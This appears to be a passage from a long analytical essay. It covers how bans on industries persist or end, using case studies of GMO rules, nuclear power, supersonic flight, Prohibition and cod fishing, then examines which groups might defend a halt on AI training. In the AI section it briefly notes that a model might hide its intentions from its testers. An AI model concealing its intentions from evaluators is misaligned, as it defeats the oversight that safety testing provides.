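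Swiss farmers and food companies supported the ban, but how much they gained from it is uncertain. According to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025), Peter Hegglin of the Centre party told the upper house in June 2025 that marketing Swiss food as GMO-free was working. Swiss food sells for much more than food in neighbouring countries, but tariffs and the appeal of Swiss origin explain much of the difference, and nobody has measured the ban's share. Supermarkets can legally import modified food but stock hardly any, which suggests that shoppers' and retailers' preferences matter more than the ban. A more plausible gain is the money saved on separate storage and testing. Farmers also had little to lose, because the modified crops available, mostly maize, soya and cotton, were of limited use to them.

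Businesses outside Switzerland also saw some benefit. In *Switzerland extends moratorium*, VLOG, the German association behind the *Ohne Gentechnik* label, called the 2021 vote good news for the whole European sector. Swissinfo reported that as the 2025 deadline approached, the Swiss Association for GMO-Free Food organised a petition, while genetic-engineering companies wanted the ban lifted.

Each extension gave the government more time. If the ban lapsed, new rules had to be ready, and writing them would have started a fight that most politicians could avoid by renewing the ban. The expiry date therefore also put pressure on people who wanted the ban to end, because they needed a replacement law that a majority would accept.

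Each deadline did reopen the question of exemptions, and in 2022 parliament told the government to prepare rules for plants bred with newer techniques. In June 2025 the upper house voted 27 to 14 against ending the ban on such plants in 2027, so about a third of those voting already wanted to treat them differently. The whaling ban has no end date, so governments have never had to vote on whether to continue it.

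### How the EU loosened its rules in 2026

The new techniques include gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants fell under the EU's existing law on modified organisms, which requires a long approval process. In July 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed loosening the rules. The Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted the new law on 17 June 2026.

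Under the law, category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, they treat it like any other plant. Plants with larger changes fall into category 2 and stay under the old rules. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then the old rules cover all these plants. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for verifying category 1.

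Seed companies and the main farm organisations won. Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural co-operatives across Europe, called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations also welcomed it, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Schuller's *Gentech* (2026) reports similar praise from Swiss Food, a platform run by Bayer and Syngenta, which are among the world's largest pesticide makers and now also own large seed businesses. Zilberman and colleagues had suggested that chemical companies might oppose the crops at first and switch to them later, and Bayer and Syngenta's present position is consistent with that later switch.

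One detail of the law doesn't fit the pesticide explanation well. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Excluding insecticide-producing plants might protect pesticide sales, but excluding weedkiller-tolerant plants gives up a way to sell more weedkiller. Environmental objections are a simpler explanation for both exclusions.

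The defenders of the old rules lost even though they were well organised, partly because they did not speak for most farmers. The companies that make modified crops could also wait, because Europe's restrictions had left them free to earn money in the Americas. Gene editing let supporters argue for a new technique without defending the old one. *Review 606*, by GMWatch, a campaign group that opposes modified crops, acknowledges the industry's success with new techniques but points out that the restrictions on older ones survived.

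The law also left the defenders some of what they wanted. Organic farmers still may not use the techniques, so the organic label still excludes them, and governments may still ban the growing of category 2 crops. Category 1 seed must be labelled, but food made from the crop need not be, so a company that sells bread as GMO-free will have to trace its grain back to the seed. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GMO-free food sector, objects to this loss of labelling and traceability, which would make it more expensive for the sector's members to guarantee that their food is GMO-free.

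Slovakia is now challenging the law in court, and a German organic plant-breeding association and others have filed a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which represents Austrian organic farmers, wants its government to support Slovakia, since Austria voted against the law. The breeders' coalition argues that the law threatens the economic viability of GMO-free farming, but its lawyer says the high threshold for admissibility is a problem, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. Private parties have to show that an EU law affects them directly, but member governments do not, so Slovakia's case is more likely to get a ruling on the law itself.

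## Can an industry recover after a long ban?

American brewers were selling legal beer again within weeks of Congress allowing it in 1933, after thirteen years of Prohibition. They still had customers and people who knew how to brew. Commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel never resumed in the United States, although the government had stopped it for only about five years. Reprocessed fuel would have cost more than the fuel it replaced.

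A ban can do lasting damage to an industry's skills, but recovery depends at least as much on whether anyone will pay for the product and whether investors trust the government not to ban it again.

### How an industry loses the ability to work

A banned industry usually loses its teams first, because owners can cut salaries at once. Suppliers with other customers can wait for the ban to end, but those that sell only to this industry have to close or make something else. The regulator can lose expertise too, so the first company to apply after a ban may wait years for workable rules.

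Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a nuclear-weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions that disarmament would have to dismantle. A government that stored the machines but dismissed the staff would keep only part of such a network.

People are hard to replace because much of what they know is tacit. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* suggests that a break of about two generations might be enough. Written knowledge would survive, but skills decay without practice, and relearning them is not necessarily easier than learning them the first time.

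Their main historical evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Physicists already understood the principle of an atomic bomb when it opened in 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for only 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The scientists had expected the military to supply a suitable gun for firing one piece of uranium into another, but had to design it themselves. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to copy an American bomb, but also had to work out a great deal on their own.

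Most of this evidence concerns people building a bomb for the first time, so it shows that written knowledge is not enough but does not show how quickly an established skill fades. MacKenzie and Spinardi also qualify their conclusion. They note that anyone who starts again knows that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, that a simpler design may be good enough, and that related industries may have kept some of the same skills alive. Many civilian industries share skills with others, so a ban on one should destroy less knowledge than its closure would suggest.

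Investors, meanwhile, will want a higher return in case the ban comes back. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and would run for 30 years, and investors want 8 per cent a year. It then has to earn about $89 million a year after running costs. If they see a 5 per cent chance each year of a new ban that would make the plant worthless, the return they need while it runs is:

1.08 ÷ 0.95 − 1 = 13.7 per cent

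The plant now has to earn about $140 million a year, or 57 per cent more. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a ban can keep an industry closed after the government has lifted it. A government can remove most of the premium by lending the money itself, guaranteeing a price, or promising to compensate the owners if it reinstates the ban.

### Nuclear fuel reprocessing in the United States

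Reprocessing separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel so they can go into new fuel. Plutonium can also go into bombs, and India used reprocessed plutonium in its first nuclear test in 1974. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford called for a pause in commercial reprocessing, and in April 1977 Jimmy Carter deferred it indefinitely. Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in October 1981. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, he wanted private industry to take the initiative, and people began to speculate about a revival at Barnwell, an unfinished plant in South Carolina.

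In *Nuclear White Elephant*, Stucker (1982) called Barnwell the only commercial facility in the country that could reprocess used fuel, and quoted a congressional aide who doubted that lifting the ban would "make any real difference". The aide was right, since Barnwell's owners closed it at the end of 1983 without reprocessing any, and no other company built a commercial plant.

The industry was in trouble before the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* records that General Electric gave up on its plant at Morris, Illinois, in 1972. The only commercial plant that ever operated in the country, at West Valley, New York, shut down the same year for rebuilding. Its owner abandoned it in September 1976, a month before Ford's statement, because new safety requirements had made the rebuilding too expensive. GAO also cites falling forecasts for nuclear power, which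 reduced the likely demand for recycled fuel. But Exxon applied in 1976 for a licence to build a large plant, so at least one rich company still expected a market.

The government's other decisions made reprocessing less attractive. Carter proposed to give Barnwell no federal money, and later in 1977 the Department of Energy announced that it would take utilities' used fuel, according to GAO's *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* (1978). A 1982 law then transferred responsibility for the waste from industry to the federal government (*Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy*). Utilities that could pay the government a fee to take their waste had little reason to pay more for reprocessing.

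Lost skill can't explain the failure in the 1980s, because the government kept reprocessing for its own weapons until the end of the Cold War (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The country therefore still had experienced people for about a decade after Reagan lifted the ban. Fear of another ban is harder to rule out, since one president had stopped Barnwell when it was nearly complete and a later one could have done the same. But the prospect of profit would have given investors a reason to take that risk, and falling prices for fresh uranium made a profit less likely.

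In late 2026 the United States still has no commercial reprocessing plant. *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Larson and Holt, 2025) reports that about 91,000 tonnes of used fuel remain at nuclear plants and that the House Appropriations Committee has called for commercial reprocessing by 2033. Congress has provided more than $2 billion to demonstrate advanced reactors, including types that could reuse plutonium many times. Oklo, which designs small reactors, announced in 2025 that it would build a recycling plant in Tennessee and hoped to open it in the early 2030s.

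Lost skill probably matters more now than it did in 1981, since few Americans have worked in a commercial reprocessing plant. But France has reprocessed fuel commercially for decades, and an American company could buy French technology. The cost of recycled fuel remains a bigger obstacle than lost skill.

### Nuclear power in Germany, Sweden, Belgium and Italy

Four European countries decided to give up nuclear power, and three of them have since changed course. None had a new reactor under construction in late 2026.

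| Country | Decision to stop | Reversal | What remains or has restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2011 law | None | Nothing; the last three reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Sweden | 1980 referendum | Laws of 2010, 2023 and 2025 | Six older reactors |
| Belgium | 2003 law | May 2025 law | Two older reactors, extended to 2035 |
| Italy | 1987 referendum | Government bill of 2025 | Nothing; the last reactors closed in 1990 |

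Germany's parliament voted 513 to 79 in June 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, to close every reactor by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, parliament let the last three run until 15 April 2023. Some Christian Democrats later wanted to examine a restart, but the plants' owners, E.ON, RWE and EnBW, did not. They had spent years preparing for closure and had begun taking the reactors apart. Their staff had retired or moved to dismantling work, and a restart would have required new fuel, new safety reviews and a change in the law that the next government could reverse. Some supporters of nuclear power argued that engineers could still repair several reactors, which may have been true for a while, but nobody offered to pay for the repairs and take the political risk.

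In the United States, by contrast, a reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. American law had never banned it, and its owner had not dismantled it. Five years later, the owner decided to restart it after Microsoft, which operates data centres, agreed to buy its electricity for twenty years.

Lifting a ban may do little by itself, as in Sweden. After the 1980 referendum, parliament decided to close all reactors by 2010, but most were still running then. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones at the same sites. No company did so. Electricity was cheap and the state taxed nuclear capacity, and in 2015 the owners decided to close four reactors early.

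Swedish interest in nuclear power returned after electricity prices rose and Russia invaded Ukraine. A new government removed the limits on the number and location of reactors. In May 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors, which shifted to the state much of the risk that had kept private investors away. Vattenfall, the state-owned power company, plans to build small reactors beside its Ringhals plant. A group of industrial companies, including large electricity users such as the lorry maker Volvo and the steelmaker SSAB, agreed to take a 20 per cent stake in the project.

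In Belgium, a 2003 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to forty years. The war in Ukraine led the government to keep two of the seven running for another ten years. Engie, the French company that operates them, agreed only after the state took a half share in the two reactors and accepted responsibility for the waste in return for €15 billion from the company. Parliament repealed the 2003 law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Engie still said it had no interest in new reactors, and three more existing ones closed during 2025.

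Italy has been without nuclear power the longest. Voters turned against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A government tried to bring it back in 2009, but about 94 per cent of those voting rejected the plan in a referendum three months after the Fukushima accident. In 2025 the present government approved a bill to allow nuclear power again. Steelmakers and other industrial users want steadier electricity prices, and ministers also cite the needs of data centres. The power company Enel, the engineering firm Ansaldo Energia and the defence company Leonardo set up a joint company in 2025 to study small reactors.

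A ban at home need not end an industry's work. During Italy's ban, Ansaldo continued to service reactors abroad and help build them. Italian suppliers therefore kept some nuclear skills for thirty-five years, although no Italian operator has recently run a reactor in Italy.

Concerns about energy security did the most to change policy in Sweden and Belgium. At least in Sweden, industrial users have gone further than data-centre companies by investing in a project. But a government that wants new reactors still has to find a company willing to build them, and so far those companies have asked the state to share the risk.

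### Supersonic flight over the United States

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to find out whether people would tolerate them, and many would not. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971 (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States.

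The American project therefore ended two years before the ban took effect. The prospect of a ban did more harm to Concorde, its British and French rival, because a ban would leave it mainly with ocean routes. But Concorde also burned a lot of fuel and carried only about 100 passengers. In January 1973, shortly before the FAA made the ban final, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor.

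According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted in 1973 to stop sonic booms from reaching people, and it thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without causing them. It offered special permits to let someone demonstrate this. The ban therefore had a plausible condition for ending but no deadline for review, and it lasted more than fifty years.

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban by 3 December. The agency missed that deadline but published a proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in March that would give the FAA a year to remove the ban, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. The FAA aims to finish its new standards by mid-2027,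 and the ban stays in force until the agency adopts a final rule.

The proposal replaces the speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft may fly supersonically if the pressure of its boom at the ground stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 2 pounds per square foot, about eighteen times the proposed limit. Pilots can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, in which they fly high and only slightly faster than sound, so that warmer air below bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. An airliner that flew over land as fast as Concorde flew over the ocean would still break the rule.

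The FAA has also had trouble writing rules for aircraft that did not exist. In 1978 it lacked the technical information to set take-off and landing noise limits for future supersonic airliners. It proposed limits in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research. In June 2026 it said it would propose a second supersonic rule later that year (FAA, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The international standard is not due until about 2031.

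Boom Supersonic, the company with the most to gain, was founded in Denver in 2014, after Concorde had retired. In January 2025 it flew a small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound. Boom Supersonic (2025) described the XB-1 as the first supersonic jet built from airliner technology. Engineers compared thousands of designs by computer simulation, built the aircraft almost entirely from carbon fibre, and used conventional jet engines. For its planned airliner, Overture, Boom is working with established aerospace companies such as Honeywell, Collins Aerospace and Safran Landing Systems.

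Boom could do this because the ban had covered only one way of flying. Engineers at ordinary aircraft companies had improved materials, engines and simulation for decades, and air forces had kept flying supersonic aircraft. This case fits well with the exception MacKenzie and Spinardi made for knowledge preserved in related fields.

Supersonic aircraft companies have had more trouble finding money and engines than engineers. Aerion, a rival that planned a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money, despite a long list of orders. Rolls-Royce stopped working with Boom in 2022, and Boom decided to develop its own engine. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic (2025) announced $300 million of new investment and an order for 29 gas turbines from Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centres. The turbines use the same core as Boom's jet engine, and Boom plans to use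 the proceeds from selling them to pay for the airliner.

Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from American Airlines, United Airlines and Japan Airlines, but it has not yet built an Overture. Its case shows that newcomers can get a ban reconsidered without help from the old industry, but it is not yet clear whether passengers will pay enough to keep a supersonic airline in business.

### How alcohol came back

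The US ban on alcohol was formally harder to repeal than the whaling ban is, because it was part of the Constitution. Repeal needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 48 states could have blocked it. Yet the Senate approved repeal in February 1933 by 63 votes to 23, the House approved it by 289 to 121, and the required 36 states had ratified it by 5 December.

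In *The Price of Prohibition*, the economist Donald Boudreaux and the lawyer Adam Pritchard argue that taxes explain much of the timing of Prohibition. Before the First World War, the federal government got about a third of its revenue from taxes on alcohol and could hardly afford to ban it. Congress then expanded the income tax, which rose from about 16 per cent of revenue in 1916 to almost two-thirds in 1918. Congress passed the largest of these tax increases in October 1917 and proposed the Prohibition amendment two months later.

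The Depression reversed this. Measured in 1930 dollars, income-tax receipts fell from $2.4 billion in 1930 to less than $1 billion in 1933. The Democrats' 1932 platform called for repeal partly to provide "a proper and needed revenue". A leading House supporter of repeal said in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument. Alcohol taxes rose from 2 per cent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 per cent in 1936.

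The usual explanation for repeal is that people ignored Prohibition and the government could not enforce it. Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that Congress could simply have stopped funding enforcement, as states have done with old laws against adultery. People could then have drunk without fear of arrest, but the government could not have taxed the trade. This is a good answer to the idea that failure alone brought repeal, but it does less to separate the need for tax revenue from the Depression's other effects, such as the hope that brewing would create jobs and the large Democratic majorities elected in 1932. They accept that public opinion also helped.

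The campaign for repeal began before revenue collapsed. Its main organisation was the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, whose leaders included Pierre and Irénée du Pont of the chemical company. They did not make alcohol, but they hoped that taxing it would reduce their income tax. After 1928 the association encouraged new groups, and women, lawyers and veterans joined the cause, according to a history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. This made it harder for supporters of Prohibition to claim that only drinkers, the liquor trade and businessmen seeking tax cuts wanted repeal. Trade unions also supported repeal, and some of their better-paid members hoped for lower income taxes too.

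Those members got a small tax cut, but the du Ponts did not, because income-tax rates fell only for people earning up to $20,000. The du Ponts' money and connections had still helped build a campaign that the ruined brewers could not have led.

Congress sent the repeal of Prohibition to state conventions of elected delegates instead of state legislatures, where rural areas that favoured the ban were overrepresented. As a result, the rule that three-quarters of states must ratify an amendment gave the ban's defenders much less protection.

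American brewing recovered quickly after Prohibition. The country had about 1,300 breweries in 1915 and more than 700 in 1934. Some companies had kept their plants running and their staff employed by making weak beer, malt syrup, soft drinks or ice cream, and people had gone on drinking illegally, so the market had never disappeared. Many smaller breweries closed for good, and larger companies took much of their trade.

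Boudreaux and Pritchard give one reason the same argument might fail against today's drug laws. American police can keep some of the assets they seize from dealers, so a legal market that raised tax revenue for Congress would also reduce police income. This gives the police a financial reason to defend the ban.

### When fishers have moved on

Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador in July 1992, at first for two years, after overfishing had destroyed most of the stock. About 30,000 people lost their work. Many of those who stayed in fishing turned to snow crab and shrimp, which became worth more than cod had been.

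The government ended the moratorium in June 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. The union that represents inshore fishers opposed the terms because large offshore trawlers would get a share, although the government had promised the first 115,000 tonnes to inshore and Indigenous fishers. The union's members wanted to catch cod, so they had not become defenders of the ban. But they had other income and could hold out for better terms, which the workers of 1992 could not have done for long.

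### What ended these bans

None of the restrained industries ended its ban by persuasion alone. A new president lifted the halt on reprocessing, and a fall in tax revenue helped wealthy outsiders repeal Prohibition. War and high electricity prices changed nuclear policy in Sweden and Belgium. A new company and a president who wanted the United States to lead the world in supersonic flight reopened debate over the 1973 ban. Canada reopened the cod fishery after its scientists changed their assessment of the stock.

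A ban can remain vulnerable even after the industry it restrains has become weak. Brewers were politically weak in 1932, and Boom had no industry behind it in 2014. New allies can emerge for reasons that have little to do with the old industry, such as a budget deficit or an energy shortage. Their goals may also differ from the old industry's. For example, the FAA's proposal would allow quiet supersonic flight but would not bring back Concorde.

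These cases are hand-picked, and most are famous because somebody lifted the ban or tried to, so they are no guide to how often bans end. The whaling ban and Switzerland's ban on modified crops are still in force, and nobody has counted the banned products that customers forgot and no newcomer tried to revive.

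## Who would defend a halt on AI training?

Many supporters of a halt on AI training describe it as temporary, but critics have warned that it might not stay temporary. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He also warned that people with moral or economic reasons to keep a ban, such as fear of losing their jobs, could take over a pause that its first supporters meant to be short.

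### Why a temporary halt might last

Barnett thought governments could impose such restrictions by banning advanced AI outright, extending a ban they had meant to be temporary, or writing safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. His example of an extended ban was Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months after the Fukushima accident and then decided to close all of it. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures, which weakens the example.

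He expected governments to extend a halt on AI training by default. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe, he doubted they could do it even within decades, because a model might hide its intentions from the people testing it. Chips and training methods would also keep improving during the halt, so the first models trained after it could be far more capable than the last ones trained before. A longer halt would make that jump bigger and make governments more nervous about ending the halt.

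Barnett did not think this could go on for ever. As training gets cheaper, more countries and companies can break the ban, and he thought that keeping a ban for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises the debate where he argued this, reports that most participants expected any pause to be temporary. But David Manheim, who favoured a pause while governments set up a regulator, was mostly convinced after the debate that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

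The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. In the last of the fourteen, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks the risk depends on who imposes the halt:

| Who halts | What would end the halt | Risk that it becomes permanent, in Bostrom's view |
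|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, alone | A competitor catches up | Low |
| One government | The government changes its rules | Higher |
| Many governments, by treaty | The members agree to resume | Highest, because development could continue nowhere |

Bostrom thinks a government is less likely to get stuck in a halt if it acts on technical advice than if it acts after a mass movement has stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. But campaigners may need a mass movement to get a halt at all.

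He also suggests how decision-makers could postpone the end of a halt again and again without ever choosing to make it permanent. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who is keen to swim until the moment of entering cold water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting a halt costs a government 10 units of worry and blame at once and brings 15 units of benefit a year later. Suppose also that the government divides the value of anything *D* years away by 1 + *D*:

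- Lifting the halt today costs 10 and brings 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, so the government waits.
- Lifting it in five years costs 10 ÷ 6 = 1.7 and brings 15 ÷ 7 = 2.1, so the government plans to do it then.

Five years later the figures are 10 and 7.5 again, and the government sets another date.

People with consistent preferences could also delay AI endlessly. Someone who is neither old nor seriously ill may prefer to wait decades for safer AI, and if such people always hold office, each new group of officials will have the same reason to wait as the last. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

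Neither author looks closely at interest groups. Barnett mentions them in passing, and Bostrom's postponement needs no lobby at all.

### Campaign groups

PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023, campaign directly against the development of more dangerous AI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* aims to get governments to prohibit superintelligence. In an early campaign, ControlAI met 70 British MPs and peers and persuaded 31 of them to publicly oppose superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills in both Britain and the United States to ban it.

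The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. It organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months.

All three groups wanted limits on AI before any halt existed, so they don't meet the first condition for a defender created by a ban. But a halt could still change them. PauseAI has a single cause, unlike the wildlife groups that defend the whaling ban, which also campaign for other animals. If PauseAI won a halt, its members would have to defend it, ask for a stricter one, or find something else to do. Its donors might also decide the job was done and stop giving.

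Parts of the movement are short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with other AI safety work. Gates founded one of these groups and was appealing for donations, so the description may be somewhat exaggerated.

Election committees have raised more. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) reported that researchers, tech workers and individual donors were backing candidates from both main American parties. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that three committees that favour AI safety rules announced new money in the same week of October. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in donations, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave $3 million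 to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a politician who has long campaigned on AI safety. These sums show that people will fund campaigns for AI regulation, but not how many donors want a halt, since someone can support mandatory testing and still want development to continue.

The wider public sympathises but has other priorities. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online creators with over 300 million subscribers, asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The subscriber count measures the creators' reach rather than support for the call, and may include the same person more than once. A halt that relied on this support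 would be hard to sustain once news coverage faded, unless smaller groups with more at stake kept defending it.

### Workers and neighbours of data centres

Trade unions have members, regular income and experience of lobbying. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. So did PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and several religious organisations. The coalition is broad, but signing a declaration takes little effort, and signing this one does not commit a union to spending its members' money on defending a training halt.

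A halt would also give unions less than they might expect. Actors already worry about software that copies their voices and faces, and that software would stay on sale if existing models remained in service. A halt would do more for workers whose jobs are done badly by existing models, because it would delay better models that could replace them. Few of these workers would know that the halt had saved their jobs, so a union would have to persuade them.

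Local opponents of data centres won nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in the United States in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which used a count by CNBC. They complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which are concerns whether or not a model is dangerous. The industry has noticed the opposition. Before the votes, a pro-AI political committee had set up a separate committee to support data centres, and Hashim and Irwin report that it spent $400,000 on one candidate in South Carolina.

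A training halt would help these residents by reducing demand for new data centres, although companies would still need some to run existing models. Local groups could become useful allies of a halt, but they could also lose interest, because people who organised to stop a building near their homes have little reason to keep meeting once nobody wants to build there.

### Safety researchers and evaluators

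In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought a ban on developing superintelligence would be good "for the foreseeable future".

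Employees can sometimes change what their companies' leaders do. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to a committee opposed to AI regulation after staff objected. This is better evidence of influence than most campaign groups have, although it involved a donation rather than a law.

It is less clear that safety researchers would want a halt to last. They might get more money and attention if safety research were exempt, but some would lose the chance to study the more advanced models that interest them most. Participants in the 2023 debate pointed out that research on controlling AI goes better with such models to experiment on. Bostrom likewise expects safety work to progress fastest once a highly capable system exists, so he prefers a short pause then to a long one earlier. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, would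 have fewer new ones to test.

Researchers would matter most if the halt could end only when developers had shown that they could control the next generation of models, because governments would ask researchers to judge whether developers had done so. The whaling commission's scientists were in a similar position and unanimously recommended a method for setting safe catch limits. AI researchers might find it harder to agree, because statisticians can estimate the margin of error in a whale count, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that a model is hiding its intentions.

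### An inspection body

An agency that enforced a halt would be a new defender of it, staffed by people whose jobs did not exist before. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to pause their most advanced work until the department had set safety rules, and would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

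Under these terms the pause ends when the department finishes its rules, so slow drafting or a budget cut could prolong it without anyone voting to extend it. But the department's staff would not need the pause to keep their jobs, because approving new models would probably take more people than enforcing a ban. An agency that existed only to check that nobody was training would have a stronger interest in prolonging the halt, because it would have no work once the halt ended.

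Pierson expected officials to matter most where a policy needs intrusive administration, and a training halt would need it. Governments would have to track advanced chips and restrict their export. If the United States and China agreed to suspend large training runs, as Bostrom imagines, inspectors might visit the biggest data centres to check that they were idle.

The inspectors' work would also grow. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips when a halt begins, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years it would take about 3,000 chips, so inspectors would have to watch many more buildings, including some whose owners didn't consider themselves part of the AI industry. The agency would have a good case for a bigger budget each year, but it would annoy more people. Astral Codex Ten predicts that people who dislike AI enough to accept a ban will stop supporting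 it when it interferes with their laptops or gaming computers.

Officials tend to be cautious even when they have no wish to keep a ban. They will be blamed if they approve a dangerous model, but few people will notice the benefits lost if they hold back a safe one. The blog gives the example of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and says it prevented anyone from building a nuclear plant from 1975 to 2023. That is wrong, because dozens of American reactors opened in those years, most of them ordered before the commission existed. High building costs and cheap gas also discouraged companies from ordering more. The example supports a weaker claim, that an industry can remain legal and heavily regulated for decades without much public protest.

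### Companies with a model to sell

A halt that left existing models in service would keep much better ones off the market. The leading AI developers would then be both the restrained industry and a competing industry, earning more from their existing models because nobody could sell a much better one. DuPont was in a similar position when it made both CFCs and their substitutes, but it had to build new plants before it could gain from the ban, while AI developers would already have the product.

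How much the leader gained from a halt would depend on the law's wording. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, and a rival's scores 80. If the law forbids anyone to train a model above 100, the rival can catch up. If it forbids each company to train anything better than it already has, the rival stays at 80 for as long as the halt lasts. California's limits on building have lasted for decades and have benefited homeowners in a similar way, by keeping new houses scarce and so raising the value of existing ones.

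The suspicion that AI companies might welcome a slowdown has already led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They allege that the rivals illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

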